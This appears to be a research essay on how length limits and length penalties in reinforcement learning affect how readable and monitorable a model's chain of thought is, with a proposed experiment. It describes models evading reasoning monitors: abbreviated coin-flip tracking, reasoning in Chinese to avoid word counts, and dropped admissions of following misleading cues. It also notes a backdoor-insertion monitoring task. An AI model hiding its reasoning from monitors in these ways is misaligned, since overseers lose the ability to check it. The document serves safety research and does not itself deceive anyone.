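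The 12 models also differed in size, training and writing style, so the comparison cannot show what a longer training limit would do to any one of them. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with a limit of 8K tokens and the other with 24K, then run each copy at several reasoning lengths. If monitorability depended only on how much the model wrote, the two copies would score the same at equal lengths. Any difference at equal lengths would come from what they had learned under the different limits.

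## Whether a length schedule can keep the reasoning readable

A developer who wants readable reasoning needs to know which length limits remove clutter and which remove steps a reader depends on. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for rewards, predicting when a reward on the chain of thought will make it harder to monitor. One of the paper's experiments used a length penalty, so its framework is a useful starting point for length limits.

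### Rewards that conflict with the task

Kaufmann and colleagues split the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether a program passes its tests. The chain-of-thought reward depends only on the text of the reasoning. The reasoning becomes harder to monitor when no text can both earn the chain-of-thought reward and describe the computation that the output reward requires.

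Take a coding model that has found a way to cheat on its tests. The two rewards could be related in three ways:

- In conflict: a monitor penalises any mention of cheating. The model can earn both rewards only by cheating without writing about it.
- Orthogonal: the model earns a reward for writing in capital letters. It can still announce its plan to cheat, in capitals.
- Aligned: the model earns a reward for valid reasoning steps. Writing such steps also helps it solve the task properly.

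The framework predicts that only conflicting rewards reduce monitorability. It assumes that models start out writing down the critical steps of hard problems and need that text to solve them. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything could drop the text without performing worse.

The two rewards are also harder to separate in practice. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can still hide bad behaviour in the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also write safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. A harmless length limit therefore does not guarantee readable reasoning.

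### The coin-flip experiment

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks, trying different pairs of rewards on each. In one, a model had to work out the final state of a coin after a sequence of flips, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model put a backdoor in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor.

In the coin-flip task, the conflicting reward was a length penalty, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe as applying to reasoning above a fixed length. This makes it closer to a length limit than a penalty on every token would be. The model needed to track the flips but lost reward if it wrote them all out in full. It switched to abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about.

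Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is why some earlier studies found no loss of monitorability. In their view, the training pressure was too weak to overcome the models' tendency to write out their reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that an earlier study by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but that models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably count very few. A token limit avoids this problem, although it still favours any language or notation that fits more meaning into each token.

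Useful shorthand may also be hard to discover. The forum post *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a small model trained with a direct reward for illegible reasoning. Even in the longest runs, its illegible reasoning performed far worse than legible reasoning did in very short runs. Training reached about 4 million generations, compared with about 1.1 million rollouts in DeepScaleR's entire 8K stage. If a model struggles to learn shorthand when training rewards illegibility directly, it seems unlikely to learn it by accident on contest mathematics. Coin flips are much easier to abbreviate, because a single letter can record each one.

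### When a limit conflicts with the task

Kaufmann and colleagues did not test length limits, so applying their framework here is an inference. A limit conflicts with the task if it is shorter than the shortest plain-language response that contains every step the model needs to write. A higher limit leaves room for readable reasoning, even if the model has to cut other text to fit.

Suppose a model has to track 400 coin flips and must write something after each one to do so. It uses 12 tokens of plain English per flip, or 4,800 for all the flips, and adds 5,000 tokens of hesitation and rechecking. An abbreviation would take 2 tokens per flip.

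| Length limit | What the model has to cut | Relation to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | Nothing | No pressure |
| 8,000 tokens | 1,800 of the 5,000 extra tokens | Orthogonal |
| 4,000 tokens | All the extra text, and the plain wording of at least 80 flips | In conflict |
| 1,000 tokens | All the extra text, and the plain wording of at least 380 flips | In conflict |
| 500 tokens | More than abbreviation can save | In conflict, and the model must skip steps or fail |

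The change comes at 4,800 tokens, about half of the 9,800 the model originally wrote. This point can't be inferred from the model's average length alone, because another model might also write 9,800 tokens but need 9,000 of them, and then even the 8,000-token limit would conflict with the task.

A limit far below the necessary length may not produce shorthand at all. GRPO can reinforce abbreviations only if some rollout already uses them successfully, and under a 1,000-token limit perhaps none would, so every rollout would score 0. Limits just below the necessary length are riskier. At 4,500 tokens, a response fits once it abbreviates 30 of the 400 flips, which some rollouts might do by chance. A schedule that lowers the limit in small steps could recreate this situation at every step, so it seems more likely to produce shorthand than one that raises the limit. A penalty that grows with every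 excess token carries a similar risk, because it always gives a higher reward to the slightly more abbreviated of two correct responses.

Some problems also need longer responses than others. An 8K limit may only remove repetition from the response to an easy algebra problem while cutting essential steps from the response to a hard one in the same batch. Skywork's model kept its accuracy after its average AIME response fell to 5,400 tokens, so 8K was probably enough for most of those problems. Qwen3.5-4B lost 22 points after training at 8K, which suggests that the limit was too short for many of its problems, although Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test whether the remaining text was readable.

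### Filler, steps and admissions

*ExpThink* tested a length reward and counted words that signal hesitation or a change of approach, such as "wait" and "but". Its method cut these words by 78.8%, while average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, so the words became about 40% rarer per step. We would expect this if the method removed filler, though some of those words may have introduced useful checks. Responses also shrank more on the easiest MATH problems (79.8%) than on the hardest (65.4%).

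*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes the opposite case. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model already solved school arithmetic problems in 78 tokens on average, so it had little to remove. The researchers subtracted 0.005 from its reward for every token:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
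| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The total reward in the last column rose as accuracy fell, which shows that training worked as intended. Omitting steps reduced the reward less than writing them did. The model evidently did not learn a shorthand good enough to preserve its accuracy, which fits the idea that useful shorthand is hard to learn. A hard limit of 100 tokens would have done little to shorten most of these responses.

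Falling accuracy is therefore a helpful warning sign, but a model can lose text that matters only to a monitor without becoming less accurate. For example, it can give the answer a cue suggests without admitting that it followed the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues examined how such admissions disappear in medical questions with misleading cues. After Qwen3-8B was trained to a prompted target of 512 tokens, the monitor judged that it had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

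An admission takes only a sentence, so almost any length limit leaves room for one. But the verifier doesn't reward admissions, and a model that needs to save tokens loses little by dropping a sentence that doesn't help it reach the answer. The admission might therefore disappear even under a limit that has room for it, which would count as orthogonal under the framework.

A length penalty can also make a model's reasoning more likely to disclose its use of a hint. For the forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained two small models with a length penalty on correct answers and tested a third model from an earlier study. As the penalty shortened responses, models that switched to a hinted answer became more likely to present the hint as a basis for that answer. For the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B model, about 59% of the increase remained after the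 researchers accounted for shorter responses, and they could not explain it.

The earlier study reported a decline because it counted any mention of the hint, whereas Feron and his co-author counted only reasoning that relied on it. A response that says "the professor thinks the answer is B, but I should decide for myself" is faithful under the earlier study's rule but not under theirs. Conclusions about length can therefore reverse depending on what counts as admitting the hint's influence.

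The penalised model also took shortcuts that its reasoning did not always reveal. When it had to move one function in a long piece of code, it often left out later functions that needed no change, and a language model reading its reasoning could not detect the decision to omit them.

### Starting short and then raising the limit

A schedule could begin with a limit that removes filler, then raise it before the model learns to abbreviate or skip steps. This depends on a good first limit, which a developer could choose by sampling many responses to each training problem without a tight limit and recording the length of the shortest correct one that a monitor can still follow. The problem needs at most that many tokens. If the first limit is 8K tokens, problems whose shortest readable solution is longer should wait until a later stage.

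The truncation rate cannot show when the pressure to shorten responses becomes harmful, because it falls whether the model cuts filler or essential steps. Better signals would be a drop in accuracy at the full evaluation limit, a drop in monitor scores, or a weaker model becoming less able to continue the reasoning. The developer would need to check these throughout the first stage.

The main objection is that habits formed early in training may last. Xiong and colleagues saw most of the change in monitorability during the first 300 steps. In their mathematics runs, it rose by up to 0.11 in those steps, then fell by 0.04 from its early peak over the next 500. A short first stage would usually cover those first 300 steps.

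Wording habits learned in training can also spread to new sentences. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured data into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, and usually one was shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". When the model was trained with a length penalty and no penalty for departing from the starting model, it almost always preferred the short form. This preference carried over to other sentences with an optional "that" outside the training set, but to only one of four unrelated constructions.

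These changes are mild compared with undecodable abbreviations, since a reader can easily supply a missing "that". The runs with no length penalty are more worrying for a staged schedule. The reward did not favour either form, and the model's wording drifted until it used the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Once a developer raises a length limit, the verifier likewise gives equally accurate plain and abbreviated responses the same score if both fit, so training does not reward a return to plain wording unless plain wording is also more accurate.

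A penalty for departing from the starting model would encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable. Such a penalty slowed the shift to short forms in experiments by Clark and colleagues, and preserved more of the model's accuracy at 64K in experiments by Zavidnyi and colleagues. But *FastCuRL* gained accuracy when it removed a nearly identical penalty late in training, along with most of its bonus for varied output. Developers may have to give up some accuracy to protect readability.

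Some habits are also easy to reverse. Feron and his co-author asked a model to find one spelling mistake in a long text. Training with a length penalty lowered its accuracy from 94% to 84%, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. When they told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had not lost the longer method. No one has shown that raising a length limit would have the same effect.

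### Starting long

A developer could instead start with a limit well above the length needed to solve nearly every problem. The limit would then mostly cut off loops and repetition, and the model would never need shorthand. This also suits models that already reason at length, because a short first limit can reduce their accuracy.

Reasoning without a length limit uses more compute and can ramble. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy can peak at an intermediate length for both mathematics and code, so unlimited text does not necessarily contain more useful reasoning. Xiong and colleagues compared training limits and found that unlimited text is not always easier to monitor either. Part of the drop they measured on code may depend on their choice of monitor, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with a second monitor's on code, compared with 0.98 on medical questions.

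Reasoning can also become hard to read when a model mixes languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought under a limit of 32K tokens, so a long limit does not prevent mixing. This does not show that the long limit caused the mixing, because Guo and colleagues did not train a version with a short limit for comparison. In MacDermott's study, a length penalty caused models to switch to Chinese.

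Removing length pressure may also not be enough to keep text easy for people to read. Clark and colleagues compared text from 14 language models and found that many recent ones overuse constructions that people find hard to process, such as stacks of nouns and rare word combinations. Within the Olmo family, this overuse grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. The trend can reverse, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of these constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. The study examined final outputs, not chains of thought, and did not separate length limits from the rest of training.

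### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure legibility or monitorability before and after a change in the length limit. The closest studies, by Xiong and Lewis-Lim and their colleagues, kept each limit fixed during training.

Xiong and colleagues showed that a second training stage can change monitorability considerably when the training data changes. They trained models first on mathematics, code and science, then on tasks that require following precise instructions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, peak monitorability was 0.57 with the second stage and 0.42 without it; for Qwen3-4B, it was 0.64 and 0.54. Later training can therefore change a model's monitorability after the first stage, but changing the length limit might not have the same effect as changing the tasks.

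The earlier proposal was to train copies of one model with the limit fixed at 8K or 24K. A direct test would add copies whose limit rises from 8K to 16K and then 24K. Comparing these with the fixed 8K runs would show whether raising the limit reverses changes that would otherwise remain. All the runs should use the same mix of problems throughout, because harder problems can lower monitorability on their own. They should also use the same number of rollouts per prompt, sampling temperature and penalty for departing from the starting model.

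Each run should receive the same number of processor hours. Runs with short limits would then complete more steps, so the researchers should also save checkpoints at equal step counts. Using at least three random seeds per schedule would help separate the schedule's effect from the kind of drift Clark and colleagues saw. At DeepScaleR's reported cost of about $4,500 per run, nine runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would cost about $40,000. Repeating them on Qwen3-4B would test whether the result depends on how the starting model learned to reason.

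The researchers would test every model just before and soon after each change in the training limit, and again at the end of training, always with the same long evaluation limit. They would compare checkpoints with similar accuracy and responses of similar length. Suppose a monitor detects hint use in 60% of short responses and 40% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 70% of the staged model's responses are short, compared with 30% of the fixed model's, the overall detection rates are 54% and 46%. This difference comes entirely from length, so it disappears when the researchers compare responses of similar length.

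Several measurements would be necessary, because each can miss a different problem:

- Two different monitors should look for the influence of hints, using separate rules for mentioning a hint and relying on it.
- A weaker model should try to continue the reasoning, as in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, who also measure redundancy and backtracking. People should read a sample too, since a monitor may decode shorthand that they cannot.
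- The researchers should check how often each model gives the same answer to the same question. After one length-target run, Olmo3-7B still named glucose as the main factor in predicting diabetes, but its consistency on that task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. Its reasoning became a much poorer guide to its answers.
- They should also measure how strongly hints change the answers. Kimi's length penalty raised one cue's effect on Olmo3-7B by 15 percentage points, so a monitor could catch the same share of cases while missing more in total.

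Coin-flip tasks of different sizes would show whether a length limit produces shorthand. Researchers know the correct state after every flip, so they can ask a reader to reconstruct each state from the model's text and count the errors. Some tasks should fit within 8K tokens when written in plain English, and others should need 12K or 20K. If the framework applies to length limits, abbreviations should appear mainly in tasks whose plain-English solution is slightly longer than the current limit.

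The sample also has to be large enough to detect a difference between models. If a monitor flags about 60% of 500 hinted answers from each of two models, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone. A real gap of 2 points would be easy to miss, and differences between seeds add more uncertainty.

If the staged models became harder to read at 8K but matched the fixed 24K models by the end, the damage would be temporary. If a gap remained at equal length and accuracy, the short stage would have had a lasting effect on readability. If the staged models ended up easier to read than the fixed ones, starting short would have a benefit beyond saving compute. None of these outcomes would show whether the same is true for agents on long tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test monitoring on such tasks, but even 32-billion-parameter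 models could not complete them reliably enough.
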